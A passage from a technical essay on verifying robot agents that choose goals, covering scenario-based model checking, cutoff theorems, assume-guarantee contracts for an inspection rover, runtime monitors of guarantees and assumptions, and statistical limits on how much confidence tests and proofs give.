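The recharge flag doubles this to 26 scenarios. If the agent passes all of them, it meets its contract for any three locations with any heats, as long as the charging position isn't one of the three. An agent that always adopts the first hot spot it receives would fail in seven of the 13 scenarios where no recharge is needed.

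An engineer can put all 26 scenarios into one test environment that picks among them at random. She still has to write a separate property for each scenario and work out the permitted targets herself.

For $n$ locations, the number of orderings $a(n)$ comes from choosing which $k$ locations share the highest heat and then ordering the rest:

$$a(n) = \sum_{k=1}^{n} \binom{n}{k}\, a(n-k), \qquad a(0) = 1$$

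This gives 75 orderings for four locations, 541 for five and more than 100 million for ten. If all 16 cells of the small map are candidates, there are about $5.3 \times 10^{15}$ orderings. These would cover every possible heat, but that is still about half the number of maps with 10 heat levels ($10^{16}$), so the method is practical only for a few locations.

Memory also increases the number of scenarios. If the agent can compare a new heat with one from the previous goal set, the ordering must include both sets. Two successive sets of three locations have 4,683 orderings. Adding a recharge flag for each set brings the total to 18,732 scenarios.

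The argument fails if the program compares a heat with a constant, as the faulty loop does by starting from heat 0. An engineer who uses heats 1, 2 and 3 to represent the 13 orderings would find no error in the 26 scenarios. The heats 1, 1, 1 and 0, 0, 0 have the same ordering, but the loop handles only the first set correctly.

She can repair the argument by including the constant 0 in the ordering. No heat is below 0, so there are then 26 orderings instead of 13. This makes 52 scenarios in total, including the one that exposes the fault.

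Arithmetic causes more trouble. Suppose the agent changes its target only if the new location is at least two levels hotter. It would switch from heat 5 to heat 8 but not from heat 7 to heat 8, although the new location is hotter both times. To rule out such operations, somebody has to read the program, or write it in a language whose compiler can forbid every operation on heats except copying and comparing.

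### From three locations to any number

Passing the 26 scenarios doesn't show that the agent handles four locations. A program that stores its candidates in a 100-element array could be correct up to that size and fail at 101. To cover every size, the engineer needs a cutoff, which is a size $c$ such that if any system of the relevant kind is correct at all sizes up to $c$, it is correct at every size.

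A cutoff is easy to prove for a simple enough agent. Suppose the agent starts with the first location on the list and remembers only one location at a time. It checks whether the next location is hotter, cooler or equally hot, and uses the same rule each time to decide whether to switch. If it is correct for every list of two locations, it must switch to a hotter location and not to a cooler one. An agent that follows this rule always remembers a hottest location so far, so it is also correct for any longer list.

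The cutoff is therefore 2. If the agent also handles the recharge flag separately from the list, six scenarios (three orderings, each with both states of the flag) cover every nonempty list, whatever the heats. This again leaves out the charging position. The array with 100 places isn't a counterexample, because a program that stops storing candidates after the hundredth doesn't follow the same rule throughout.

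Researchers have proved cutoffs for whole classes of systems. In 1995, Allen Emerson and Kedar Namjoshi studied rings of identical processes that pass a token around and may take certain actions only while holding it. For properties of a single process, checking a ring of two is enough for rings of every size. For properties of pairs of processes, such as never using a shared resource at the same time, a ring of four is enough. The token must not carry any information, and the properties can't refer to the next step, because the token takes more steps to go around a larger ring.

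Panagiotis Kouvaros and Alessio Lomuscio developed cutoff methods for multi-agent systems in the 2010s and applied them to models of robot swarms. The properties they check can describe what the agents know as well as what they do. For some classes of system, their procedures can calculate a cutoff from a description of the agents and their environment.

Krzysztof Apt and Dexter Kozen proved in 1986 that the general problem is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can determine, for every family of finite systems with one system per size, whether a property holds at every size. Suppose the system of size $n$ simulates the first $n$ steps of an arbitrary computer program. Each system is finite, so a model checker can determine whether the program stops within $n$ steps. But an algorithm that could determine whether the program keeps running at every size would solve the halting problem, which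 Alan Turing proved to be impossible. Cutoff theorems therefore need conditions on the systems they cover.

### Small scopes and long lists of goals

When engineers have no cutoff, they often check all the small cases and stop there. Daniel Jackson, who led the design of the specification language Alloy, bases this practice on what he calls the small scope hypothesis, which says that most faults have a small counterexample. If it holds, searching every case up to a modest size will find most faults. Alloy's users limit the number of objects of each kind, and the tool searches every case within those limits.

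The hypothesis is an empirical claim about the mistakes people make, not a theorem. Most of the rover's faults fit it. The agent that adopts the first hot spot fails with as few as two locations, and the loop that starts from 0 fails with one if the search includes heat 0. The array with room for 100 candidates is an exception.

Yang and Holvoet measured how quickly a check grows when each agent has several goals. They wrote the agents in vGOAL, a language for specifying autonomous decisions, and tested the method on three warehouse robots that carry workpieces from two pick-up stations to one drop-off station. Each robot has a list of deliveries and needs permission to enter a location, which prevents collisions. Their tool generates every reachable state and passes the result to NuSMV, a model checker.

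| Deliveries for each robot | States | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| One, all from the same station | 1,799 | 92 s |
| Two, with one robot using the other station | 16,139 | 57 min |
| Three, with one robot using the other station | 22,652 | 1 h 50 min |
| Three, with every robot using both stations | 45,743 | 7 h 21 min |

To find errors sooner, Yang and Holvoet check smaller systems. They first check each robot alone, after removing surplus repeats from its list. They then check all three robots together with one delivery each, for every combination of deliveries. For the last case in the table, this takes 11 checks with 24,355 states in total and about 25 minutes. They prove that an error in any of these checks means the specification is unsound, but not that a specification that passes them all is sound. None of the 11 checks would find a collision that can happen only when one robot is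 on its second delivery and another is on its first.

The table gives a reason to take such cases seriously. The only difference between the second and third rows is that each robot makes its delivery three times instead of two, but the number of states rises from 16,139 to 22,652. So at least 6,513 states can occur with three deliveries but not with two. They may all be harmless, but a check with two deliveries wouldn't examine them.

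Yang and Holvoet claim that, for a robot on its own, removing the surplus repeats doesn't change which states it can reach. Since there are only two kinds of delivery, a few short lists would then cover lists of any length. Their proof assumes that a repeated goal leads to the same states as before, which requires the robot to start it with beliefs it has already had when starting that goal. This could fail if each delivery drained the battery a little, because the robot could start its tenth delivery with less charge than it had at the start of any earlier one.

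## What the agent's evidence supports for the whole system

Designers check a goal-selecting agent to learn how the whole system will behave. A few rules of logic let them combine the contracts of separate components into a property of the system, but these rules require each contract to hold for every permitted input. If they have checked the agent only in certain scenarios, the system property follows only when the other components give the agent inputs from those scenarios.

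### Chaining contracts

The simplest rule that Luckcuck and colleagues give, R1, is for components in a line, where each one's output is the next one's input. For two components, it has four premises:

1. The first component meets its contract: $\forall\, \bar{i}_1, \bar{o}_1 \cdot \mathcal{A}_1(\bar{i}_1) \Rightarrow \Diamond\, \mathcal{G}_1(\bar{o}_1)$.
2. The second component meets its contract: $\forall\, \bar{i}_2, \bar{o}_2 \cdot \mathcal{A}_2(\bar{i}_2) \Rightarrow \Diamond\, \mathcal{G}_2(\bar{o}_2)$.
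3. The first component's output is the second's input: $\bar{o}_1 = \bar{i}_2$.
4. The first guarantee implies the second assumption: $\mathcal{G}_1(\bar{o}_1) \Rightarrow \mathcal{A}_2(\bar{i}_2)$.

The conclusion is

$$\forall\, \bar{i}_1, \bar{o}_2 \cdot \mathcal{A}_1(\bar{i}_1) \Rightarrow \Diamond\, \mathcal{G}_2(\bar{o}_2)$$

If the first component receives a permitted input, it eventually produces an output that satisfies its guarantee. By the fourth premise, this output is a permitted input for the second component, which eventually satisfies its own guarantee. The same reasoning applies to a longer line of components.

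Cardoso and colleagues apply the rule twice to a rover with three components. The first detects obstacles, the second plans routes around them, and the third picks the shortest route. They can then conclude that if the detector receives valid input, the third component eventually picks the shortest route available. This conclusion contains only the third component's guarantee. The planner's guarantee includes obstacle avoidance, so anyone who wants that in the system property has to add it back.

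This matters for goal-selecting agents because they usually come early in the chain of components. Luckcuck and colleagues apply R2, a rule for branching outputs, to an inspection rover whose agent passes its target to two planners, one for trips to the charger and one for all other trips. They conclude that if the agent's assumption holds, the planners' guarantees eventually hold, so the routes are free of obstacles. This conclusion doesn't cover whether the agent chose the right target.

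The agent has to guarantee only what the planners assume about the target. If they assume only that the target is a free cell on the map, a proof that the agent always picks such a cell is enough for the claim about routes. The harder proof about heat is needed only for a claim about where the rover goes.

### A property of the Jackal

The Jackal's agent receives input from two components, so Luckcuck and colleagues use a third rule, R3, which joins several outputs into one input. The two components have these contracts:

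| Component | Assumption | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Navigation | The rover has exactly one estimated position | It reports that the rover is at $(x,y)$ exactly when the agent has ordered a move to $(x,y)$ and the estimated position is $(x,y)$ |
| Radiation sensor | The radiation level $r$ is not negative | After an order to inspect waypoint $i$, it marks $i$ as inspected and reports the colour for $r$ |

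To apply R3, they have to show that these guarantees together imply the agent's assumption that the radiation status is green, orange or red. This is true by definition, because the status variable can't have any other value. The derived property is

$$\big(\exists!\, x, y \in \mathbb{R} \cdot \textit{position}(x,y)\big) \wedge 0 \leq r \;\Rightarrow\; \Diamond\, \mathcal{G}_A(\bar{o}_A)$$

where $\exists!$ means "there is exactly one" and $\mathcal{G}_A$ is the agent's guarantee. Given a valid position and a valid radiation level, the agent's guarantee eventually holds.

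The agent's assumption can be derived without using the guarantees of the other two components, so almost all the content of the derived property comes from the agent's contract. If the evidence for that contract is weak, the other two components can't make up for it.

R3 also assumes that a component's outputs persist once produced, so that all the agent's inputs are available together. Luckcuck and colleagues leave it to the user to ensure this. The Jackal needs outputs to persist because the agent's next-waypoint guarantee applies only when the rover is at a waypoint. Once the agent orders an inspection at waypoint 4, its current command is no longer a move, so a fresh output from navigation would report that the rover isn't at any position. Unless the earlier report, "at waypoint 4", is still in force, the guarantee doesn't require the agent to send the rover on.

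### A conclusion for the checked inputs

Luckcuck and colleagues say that their rules are only for components that engineers have already verified against their contracts. For an agent that has passed a scenario check, the second premise of R1 is therefore too strong. Let $S$ be the set of inputs that the check covered. The engineers know only that

$$\forall\, \bar{i}_2, \bar{o}_2 \cdot \bar{i}_2 \in S \Rightarrow \Diamond\, \mathcal{G}_2(\bar{o}_2)$$

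To use R1 as it stands, they would have to show that the first component's guarantee implies $\bar{i}_2 \in S$. It usually doesn't, because the first component can produce many outputs that nobody included in a scenario. But a weaker conclusion does follow. Let $\textit{Out}_1(\bar{i}_1)$ be the set of all outputs that the first component might produce for the input $\bar{i}_1$. Then

$$\forall\, \bar{i}_1, \bar{o}_2 \cdot \big(\mathcal{A}_1(\bar{i}_1) \wedge \textit{Out}_1(\bar{i}_1) \subseteq S\big) \Rightarrow \Diamond\, \mathcal{G}_2(\bar{o}_2)$$

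The system property holds for upstream inputs whose results fall in $S$. Given such an input, the first component eventually produces an output, because it meets its contract. That output is in $S$ and becomes the agent's input, and the check established that the agent handles every input in $S$ correctly. For an agent with a memory, such as the Jackal's, each element of $S$ is a whole sequence of inputs.

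Take the Jackal with its fixed list of 12 waypoints, and suppose that it takes one reading at each and that every move succeeds. The published results for the next-waypoint guarantee fit a scenario in which every reading was green. If so, $S$ contains a single sequence of 12 green reports. The sensor reports green for every level from 0 up to 120, so the system property covers infinitely many missions, namely all those in which every level is below 120. One level of 120 or more takes the mission outside the result. Adding scenarios widens it quickly:

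| Sequences in $S$ | Missions that the system property covers |
|---|---|
| 12 green readings (1 sequence) | Every level is below 120 |
| The same, and those that end with a red reading (13 sequences) | Also those where the first level of 120 or more is at least 250 |
| The same, and those that end with an orange reading (25 sequences) | Every mission with no negative levels |

The sensor helps a great deal by reducing all possible levels to three colours. But even the last row leaves out failed moves, reports that arrive while the rover is driving, and a 13th waypoint, none of which the derived property excludes. The right-hand side is also weaker, because AJPF checked 39 properties that differ from the agent's guarantee, $\mathcal{G}_A$. The conclusion is therefore that those properties hold, not that $\mathcal{G}_A$ does.

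The rescue rover gains much less from its sensor, because its agent receives heat levels as numbers. If the scenario has heat 8 in one cell and heat 5 in another, the system property covers only buildings where the sensor reports exactly those heats in those cells.

### If no agent can meet the contract

Restricting the conclusion to $S$ doesn't help if the guarantee is impossible to meet. As printed, the Jackal's contract has no correct command in 51 of the 78 situations the rover can be in. In those situations, the derived property requires the agent to eventually do something that no agent can do. The second premise of R1 is therefore false for every program, so R1 gives no reason to believe its conclusion.

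Luckcuck and colleagues expect engineers to find mistakes when they combine the contracts, and this does catch some. For instance, if the sensor could report a fourth colour, the step to the agent's assumption would fail. But that step uses only the agent's assumption and the guarantees of the components before it. When the agent is last in the line, its own guarantee is copied into the conclusion even if it is contradictory. To catch this, engineers would first have to check that each contract is realizable.

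### A guide instead of a formal link

Luckcuck and colleagues acknowledge that the link between their contracts and the checks on individual components isn't formal. They use the contracts to guide what each check should establish. One reason is that a formal link is often difficult or impossible. A neural network that recognises objects may need its own kind of testing, whereas an agent program suits a model checker. They also think the people who verify a component are best placed to choose the method, so they don't want to fix it in advance. Engineers can therefore replace one version of a component with another and verify the new one with different tools, as Luckcuck and colleagues did with the agent's Dafny version.

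The price is that nobody has proved the derived property of the actual rover. Each premise rests on a judgement that some piece of evidence is close enough to the contract. For the component that estimates the rover's position, the evidence was a review of the code. For navigation, it was 47 simulated drives to random places, which ended on average 21.4 cm from the goal. Luckcuck and colleagues had set a tolerance of 25 cm and concluded that navigation met its contract, although the worst drive ended 43 cm away. (They also report a standard deviation of 4 mm. The best result was 8 cm, and those two extremes alone put the standard deviation above 3.7 cm, so they probably meant 4 cm.)

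The earlier study that combined a model checker with Event-B used the tool CoCoSim on its inspection rover. CoCoSim checked automatically that the components' contracts together implied the system's requirements, including that the rover never runs out of battery. When Luckcuck and colleagues applied their own rules to the same rover, they could derive only that it recharges fully when it needs to. They explain that CoCoSim checks whether a requirement already written down follows from the contracts, while their rules derive whatever the contracts imply. They see their approach as an advantage for systems whose overall behaviour nobody has fully predicted.

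### Monitors that check the guarantees

To catch what the checks miss, Luckcuck and colleagues add a runtime monitor for each contract. Their tool VANDA reads a contract and extracts the component's name, its guarantees and the message channels it uses. It then translates each guarantee into a pattern that the messages must match, turning "if $P$, then $Q$" into "not $P$, or $Q$". A second tool, ROSMonitoring, adds the monitor to the robot's software as a component that reads the messages and publishes an error if one doesn't match the pattern. The monitor can read only messages, so the researchers also had to make the agent publish some of its beliefs, such as which waypoint it is at.

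The monitors added negligible time to the simulated mission, averaged over 30 runs. A monitor's running time grows only in proportion to the number of messages.

Monitors need little computation because they examine only the current run. As Cardoso and colleagues point out in their work on the simulated Curiosity rover, monitors are therefore not exhaustive like a model checker, but they can stay in place after deployment. This makes them a useful complement to a scenario check. Suppose no scenario included a red reading at waypoint 4. If the Jackal gets one on a real mission and the agent sends it on to waypoint 5, the monitor reports the mistake. By then the agent has already given the order, and the monitor wouldn't stop it from reaching the wheels because the configuration printed for the Jackal only logs messages. A hundred missions without an error also provide little evidence about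 the next one if all of them had only green readings.

Luckcuck and colleagues write that if no monitor finds a violation, the system-level property holds. This can be true only of the run so far, and only if the patterns match the contract. The pattern for the exit guarantee, which they call t3, doesn't. In the notation of the contract, it is

$$\textit{status} = \textit{green} \;\vee\; \exists x, y \cdot \textit{wayP}(x,y) = 0 \wedge \textit{command} = \textit{move}(x,y)$$

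The exit guarantee, with "not $P$, or $Q$" in place of the implication, is

$$\forall i \cdot \big(\textit{status} = \textit{green} \wedge \exists x, y \cdot \textit{wayP}(x,y) = i+1\big)$$
$$\vee\; \exists x'', y'' \cdot \textit{wayP}(x'',y'') = 0 \wedge \textit{command} = \textit{move}(x'',y'')$$

The pattern no longer includes the condition that there is a next waypoint. If the rover took a green reading at waypoint 12 and then drove back to waypoint 3 instead of leaving, t3 would match every message. The pattern for the next-waypoint guarantee also omits the end of the list, so the monitor never requires the rover to leave after its last inspection. That pattern also has a wildcard in place of the current waypoint's number, and nothing else in it connects the next waypoint to the current one.

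The omission in t3 did avoid another problem, because the exit guarantee as printed amounts to a permanent order to leave. A monitor with the full formula would have reported an error for every command except a move to the door.

The patterns also drop the contract's "eventually", which no finite run can violate. They apply to one message at a time, which makes them stricter than the contract. If a message went out after the rover reached waypoint 4 but before the agent ordered the inspection, the monitor would report an error even though the agent was about to order it.

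VANDA's monitors check guarantees but not assumptions. Luckcuck and colleagues reason that most of an agent's assumptions follow from the guarantees of the components before it, so monitoring both would duplicate work. They acknowledge that a monitor therefore can't distinguish a violated guarantee from a violated assumption. If a faulty sensor reported "purple", the agent would have no belief about danger and would send the rover on. Because t3 requires the rover to leave unless the status is green, the agent's monitor would report an error even though the sensor was at fault.

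The monitors can miss a fault altogether when an assumption about the outside world fails. Suppose the radiation detector breaks and gives a level of −5, and the sensor's program reports green. The program's guarantee doesn't specify a colour for negative levels, so it still holds, and the agent correctly sends the rover on after a green report. No monitor reports a violation, even though the rover is driving through unmeasured radiation. A monitor for the assumption $0 \leq r$ would catch this. Luckcuck and colleagues leave assumption monitors to future work.

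### Monitors that check the assumptions

*Monitoring Assumptions in Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (Sokolsky, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) gives the general reason for such monitors. Engineers can verify a component's guarantee before deployment, but they can't confirm its assumptions about the environment until they know what that environment is. The paper therefore proposes monitoring the assumptions while the system runs. Inputs often pass through a software library that changes their format before the component receives them, so engineers then need a second proof, before deployment, that an alarm corresponds to a violated assumption. For the Jackal, a monitor that receives only the colour could never detect the level of −5.

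Cardoso and colleagues had already built a monitor of this kind for the simulated Curiosity. Their Dafny proof about the agent's inputs relied on wind speed and radiation being positive, and on the environment counting as "fine" when both were below 5. The monitor checked these conditions against the messages in the simulation.

A scenario check assumes that the inputs will stay within the environment that the model checker explored, so this is the assumption to monitor. In *Recognising Assumption Violations in Autonomous Systems Verification* (2018), Ferrando, Dennis and colleagues generate both the test environment and the monitor from one description, so engineers don't have to write the assumptions twice. Their example is the cruise control agent that passed its check in a restricted environment and then caused a crash in a motorway simulation.

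The description is a trace expression, a formula for the set of event sequences that the environment may produce. An event is the arrival or withdrawal of a percept, such as "the driver is accelerating". In the example, the four percepts can arrive and be withdrawn in any order that satisfies the two constraints on how the driver uses the pedals. For the test environment, the tool works out which combinations of percepts are allowed and generates a Java program that picks one at random whenever the agent acts. AJPF explores all the allowed combinations. For the monitor, a second program uses the trace expression to track which events may come next. It updates its record after each permitted event and reports an error after any other.

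*Verifying and Validating Autonomous Systems* (Ferrando, Dennis and colleagues, 2018), a longer paper on the same work, reports a test of the generator in which the generated environment, without the two constraints, led AJPF to exactly as many states as a hand-written one. The shorter paper reports fewer states for the experiment, 949 without the constraints and 355 with them, but the constraints reduce the number of states by a similar proportion (63%, compared with 66% in the longer paper).

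In the simulation, the monitor issued a warning when the driver accelerated in unsafe conditions. If a warning occurs during testing, the developers can correct the description, generate a new environment and run AJPF again. After deployment, the system could hand control to a person or a failsafe.

The method works only if the environment and the monitor agree. Ferrando and colleagues hadn't yet proved that they do, and a formula in the longer paper shows why a proof would be useful. The formula requires the environment to include exactly one of each pair of events that can't occur together, though the surrounding text makes clear that "at most one" is meant. Taken literally, the formula leaves four combinations of percepts instead of 10 and excludes a driver who touches neither pedal. The monitor would accept such a driver, so it would give no warning that AJPF had never explored this very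 common situation. The mistake may be only in the printed formula.

For the Jackal, such a monitor would report when a mission leaves $S$. If the scenarios contained only green readings, it would raise an alarm at the first orange or red reading, just when the operators most need to rely on the agent. They would do better to add scenarios with orange and red readings and use the monitor for rarer events. For a rescue rover checked on a single map, the monitor would raise an alarm in almost every building.

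An alarm doesn't always mean danger, either. Ferrando and colleagues note that a driver who presses both pedals violates the description but may not cause a crash. Such false alarms occur because the monitored assumption reflects what the engineers chose to check, which may be stricter than the system needs. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) describes a way to compute the weakest assumption instead, which excludes only those sequences of inputs after which the rest of the system might violate its safety property. The method was designed for systems that perceive the world through a neural network. Proving that the network always satisfies the assumption was infeasible, so a monitor checks the network's outputs against it during operation. Computing the assumption requires a model of the rest of the system as states and transitions.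 An engineer could write one much more easily for the Jackal's 12 waypoints and three colours than for a rover that compares unlimited heat values.

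## How much confidence scenario checks and proofs justify

When a rover's agent passes a set of scenarios, the result proves nothing about other inputs, but it can make a high failure rate unlikely. How unlikely depends on how many scenarios the engineers ran and how they picked them. Confidence in a proof depends instead on whether the specification is right and on what the proof leaves out.

### What a run of passes shows

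Let $p$ be the probability that the agent fails in a scenario drawn at random from those it will meet in use. If the draws are independent, the probability that it passes $n$ of them in a row is $(1-p)^n$. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, use the same model to get the probability of at least one failure in $n$ inputs, $1-(1-p)^n$. To turn $n$ passes into an upper limit on $p$, we look for the value at which so many passes would have only a 5% chance:

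$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\text{so}\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

| Passes in a row | 95% upper limit on the failure probability |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 12 | 22% |
| 47 | 6.2% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

An agent that failed in more than 22% of scenarios would have less than a 5% chance of passing 12 in a row. If an agent passes all $n$ scenarios and $n$ is large, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is close to $3/n$, so showing that it fails less than once in 10,000 scenarios takes about 30,000 passes without a failure.

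A check with one fixed sequence of percepts counts as a single trial, however many properties it covers. Running it again adds no evidence if the agent always behaves the same way on the same percepts.

The 95% is not the probability that $p$ lies below the limit. To get a probability of that kind, an engineer has to state what she believed before the tests. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, prefer this approach and work out the case of an observer who starts out knowing nothing. If a program has run for $t_0$ hours without failing, the observer's probability that it survives another $t$ hours is

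$$\frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}$$

After 1,000 hours without a failure, there is an even chance that the next 1,000 will also be free of failures.

Goal-selecting agents are easier to test in large numbers than most control software because they make decisions rarely. Butler and Finelli calculate how long it would take to test a system that must have at most a $10^{-9}$ probability of failing in a 10-hour mission. If each test takes a tenth of a second, testing would take 1.14 million years for a system that receives 10 inputs per second and 31.7 years for one that receives one input per hour. They warn that slower systems usually need more time for each input and that somebody must also determine whether each answer was right. Both are easy for the rescue rover's agent, because its program only compares a list of heats and a few lines of code can confirm that no location was hotter than the chosen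 one. At a tenth of a second each, 30,000 tests would take 50 minutes, but finding 30,000 maps that resemble the buildings the rover will enter is much harder.

### Random scenarios and hand-picked ones

The limit applies only to the source the scenarios came from. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, call random testing statistically valid if each case is exactly as probable in the test as in real operation and the tester has a sound way to tell right answers from wrong ones. Littlewood and Strigini add that a program's reliability is always specific to an environment, and that nobody knows how to convert a figure for one environment into a figure for another.

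The faulty loop that starts from heat 0 shows how badly this can go wrong. It fails only when every reading is 0. If an engineer tests it on a million four-by-four maps, with each cell's heat drawn evenly from 0 to 9, it will almost certainly pass them all, which gives an upper limit of three failures in a million. But if one in 50 of the buildings the rover enters is cold throughout, the rover will fail in 2% of buildings, more than 6,000 times the limit. The limit is correct for evenly random maps, but heat in buildings isn't distributed that way.

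Hand-picked scenarios are often better at finding faults like this one, because a tester can aim them at boundaries, ties and events that occur together. But the figure of 22% doesn't apply to an agent that passes 12 of them. The tester didn't draw them from real use, so passing them doesn't establish how often the agent will fail there.

Littlewood and Strigini explain that, for software, having tested hand-picked cases harder than real ones is a weak reason to conclude that the true failure rate is lower. Engineers can reason this way about bridges, which they load more heavily than traffic ever will, because a bridge that holds 40 tonnes will also hold 30. But a program can handle heats 9 and 1 and still fail on 0. Littlewood and Strigini regard stress testing of software mainly as an aid to debugging.

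The scenarios a programmer used while writing the agent are weaker evidence still, because she will have corrected the program until it passed them. Each correction can also introduce a new fault. Littlewood and Strigini see no way to gain confidence in a correction except by running the program for a long time without a failure caused by it, so the count of passes should restart at zero after every change. They also cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of execution. Neither kind of testing is likely to find many of these faults.

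Engineers can use hand-picked scenarios to find faults in a program. Once the program is final, they can run it on a fresh random sample of scenarios to estimate how often it fails.

### The Jackal's 47 drives

Among the checks on the Jackal's components, the 47 simulated navigation drives come closest to a random sample. Luckcuck and colleagues had a program pick the destinations at random, picking again if a point was inside a tank or pillar. If every drive had ended within the tolerance, the upper limit on the failure probability would be 6.2%.

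The rover's worst drive ended 43 cm from its goal, which violates the contract. The tolerance is 25 cm, and even if it applies to each direction separately, the rover can be at most 35 cm away. Luckcuck and colleagues declared the contract met because they compared the tolerance with the average error, but the contract covers every drive.

The paper doesn't report how many drives missed. If the standard deviation was 4 cm, as seems likely, rather than the printed 4 mm, at most one drive could have been beyond 35 cm. One miss in 47 drives gives a 95% upper confidence limit of 9.7% on the miss rate. If drives miss independently at a rate of one in 47, a mission with 13 drives (12 waypoints and the return to the door) would have about a 24% chance of at least one miss.

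A miss of 43 cm may not matter for a radiation reading. If the designers set the tolerance at 50 cm, all 47 drives would pass. But they would have to base that tolerance on the sensor's requirements, and preferably set it before seeing the results.

The sample also differs from real use because on a mission the rover drives between 13 fixed places, not to random points. If those places are close to tanks, the errors there could be larger or smaller than in the sample. A better sample would repeat the actual routes.

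Luckcuck and colleagues reviewed the code for the component that estimates the rover's position instead of testing it in simulation. The simulated sensors have no noise, so the estimate for a stationary rover can't change, and a test of whether it stays constant would always pass. A thousand passes would have given an upper limit of 0.3% on the failure rate but no information about a real sensor. They suggest that a regulator might want tests with a physical robot.

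### Failure rates too low to test

Some reliability requirements are far too strict for any test to confirm. The usual target for airliners is less than one catastrophic failure per $10^9$ hours. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a system fails with probability $10^{-9}$ per 10-hour mission, observing one failure would take an average of 1,141,550 years with one copy and 114 years with 10,000 copies running in parallel.

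Littlewood and Strigini reach the same conclusion from the side of belief. If an observer wants even odds of a million hours without failure and will test for only a thousand, she must essentially believe in the million hours before she starts. A good record of past projects can't supply that belief. If a development method has succeeded $n$ times out of $n$, and we knew nothing about it beforehand, the probability that it succeeds next time is

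$$\frac{n+1}{n+2}$$

which is only 92% after 10 successes. A proof looks like a better source because it covers every input at once. Littlewood and Strigini see two problems with it. The proof may contain a mistake, and it applies to a formal description of the program and its surroundings, not to the product in the real world. They expect better techniques to reduce mistakes in proofs, but not to remove the possible mismatch with reality.

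### The probability of perfection

Littlewood and Rushby express the remaining doubt as a probability. They call a program perfect if it will never have a critical failure, however long it runs. A correct program may not be perfect, because it can meet its written specification and still fail if the specification is wrong. A proof of correctness therefore raises the probability that the program is perfect but doesn't guarantee it.

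Unlike a failure rate, the probability of perfection limits the risk of critical failure no matter how long a machine runs. A rover that fails in 0.01% of missions, the upper limit after 30,000 passes, has a 63% chance of failing at least once in 10,000 missions. If there is instead a 99% probability that its program is perfect, the chance that the program never fails critically is at least 99%, however many missions it runs. *Conservative claims for the probability of perfection* lists estimating the chance that a single system never fails in its lifetime as one of two uses for the probability of perfection.

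The other use is for systems with two channels, either of which can make the system safe. Littlewood became interested in such systems in the early 1990s through the protection system of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station. Its main channel had about 100,000 lines of code, and nobody thought it plausible to claim that the code was free of faults. The channel was allowed to fail at most once in 1,000 demands. The backup channel was hard-wired and much simpler, so it was at least conceivable to claim that it was perfect.

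Let $p_A$ be the probability that channel A fails on a random demand and $p_B$ the probability that channel B is imperfect. The system can fail only if A fails and B is imperfect. To be cautious, Littlewood and Rushby assume that an imperfect B always fails when A does. Whether B is imperfect is a fixed fact about B and tells us nothing about whether A will fail on this particular demand, so the probabilities multiply:

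$$P(\text{system fails}) \leq p_A \times p_B$$

Multiplying the failure rates of two ordinary channels would be a mistake, because some inputs are hard for both. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs each. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

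The product formula still leaves out faults that affect both channels, such as a mistake in the requirements. Littlewood and Rushby add a term $C$ for these:

$$P(\text{system fails}) \leq C + P_A \times P_B$$

Here $P_A$ and $P_B$ are an assessor's estimates of the two probabilities. In their example, $C$ is $10^{-5}$, $P_A$ is $10^{-3}$ and $P_B$ is $10^{-2}$, which gives

$$10^{-5} + 10^{-3} \times 10^{-2} = 2 \times 10^{-5}$$

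or one failure in 50,000 demands. Half of this comes from $C$. If a more thorough proof reduced $P_B$ to $10^{-4}$, the total would fall only to about $10^{-5}$. From there, the engineers would do better to work on the requirements than on the proof.

Finding a value for $P_B$ is the hard part. Littlewood and Rushby consider values from $10^{-2}$ to $10^{-4}$ credible for suitable software, but acknowledge that there is no experience in assessing such probabilities. Other researchers' findings in verified programs give some idea of where to look for problems, but don't provide a rate.

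### Bugs in verified software

In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three distributed systems with machine-checked proofs. Through code review and testing, the researchers found 16 bugs, some of which could crash servers.

The study started a short argument on a system safety mailing list. Jones (2017), in *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, posted part of the abstract, attributing the bugs to violated assumptions that the verified components relied on. Faria (2017), replying under the same title, thought this might mislead people and quoted more of the paper. The bugs were where verified parts met other parts: in the specification, in the shim layer that connects the verified code to the rest of the computer, and in auxiliary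 tools. The researchers had spent more than eight months looking for bugs in the protocols, the rules by which the computers coordinate, and had found none, though they had found such bugs in unverified systems.

Jones replied that verified systems should instead be compared with systems checked by other techniques, and that the question was which technique produces the most reliable software for a given amount of resources. That's a fair objection, and only counting bugs in finished systems can't answer it. In *Lessons from Formally Verified Deployed Software Systems*, Huang, Ebersold and colleagues (2023) still found considerable disagreement about whether building software with machine-checked proofs is practical.

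MIT's *Study of correctness of verified systems*, a set of lecture notes on the study, lists the unverified things such a system depends on, including the operating system that sends its messages and the verifier itself. It also notes that a specification may be too weak or too strong. The Jackal's agent has counterparts to most of these. Its Dafny postconditions are too weak, since they allow a move to any waypoint, and its printed contract is too strong, since no agent can meet it. The software bridge between the GWENDOLEN agent and the robot corresponds to the shim layer. AJPF checked the agent with a test environment in place of the real robot, so a bridge that lost a report of red radiation would not have affected the result.

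Compilers, which translate source code into processor instructions, allow a cleaner comparison because researchers gave verified and unverified ones the same test. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Yang, Chen and colleagues built Csmith, which generates random C programs. In three years they reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong code for others.

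According to a passage quoted in *A Clever Way to Find Compiler Bugs* (2019), CompCert, a compiler with a formal proof, had none of the middle-stage bugs that the researchers found in all the other compilers. By early 2011, its development version was the only compiler in which Csmith could find no wrong-code errors, after about six years of processor time.

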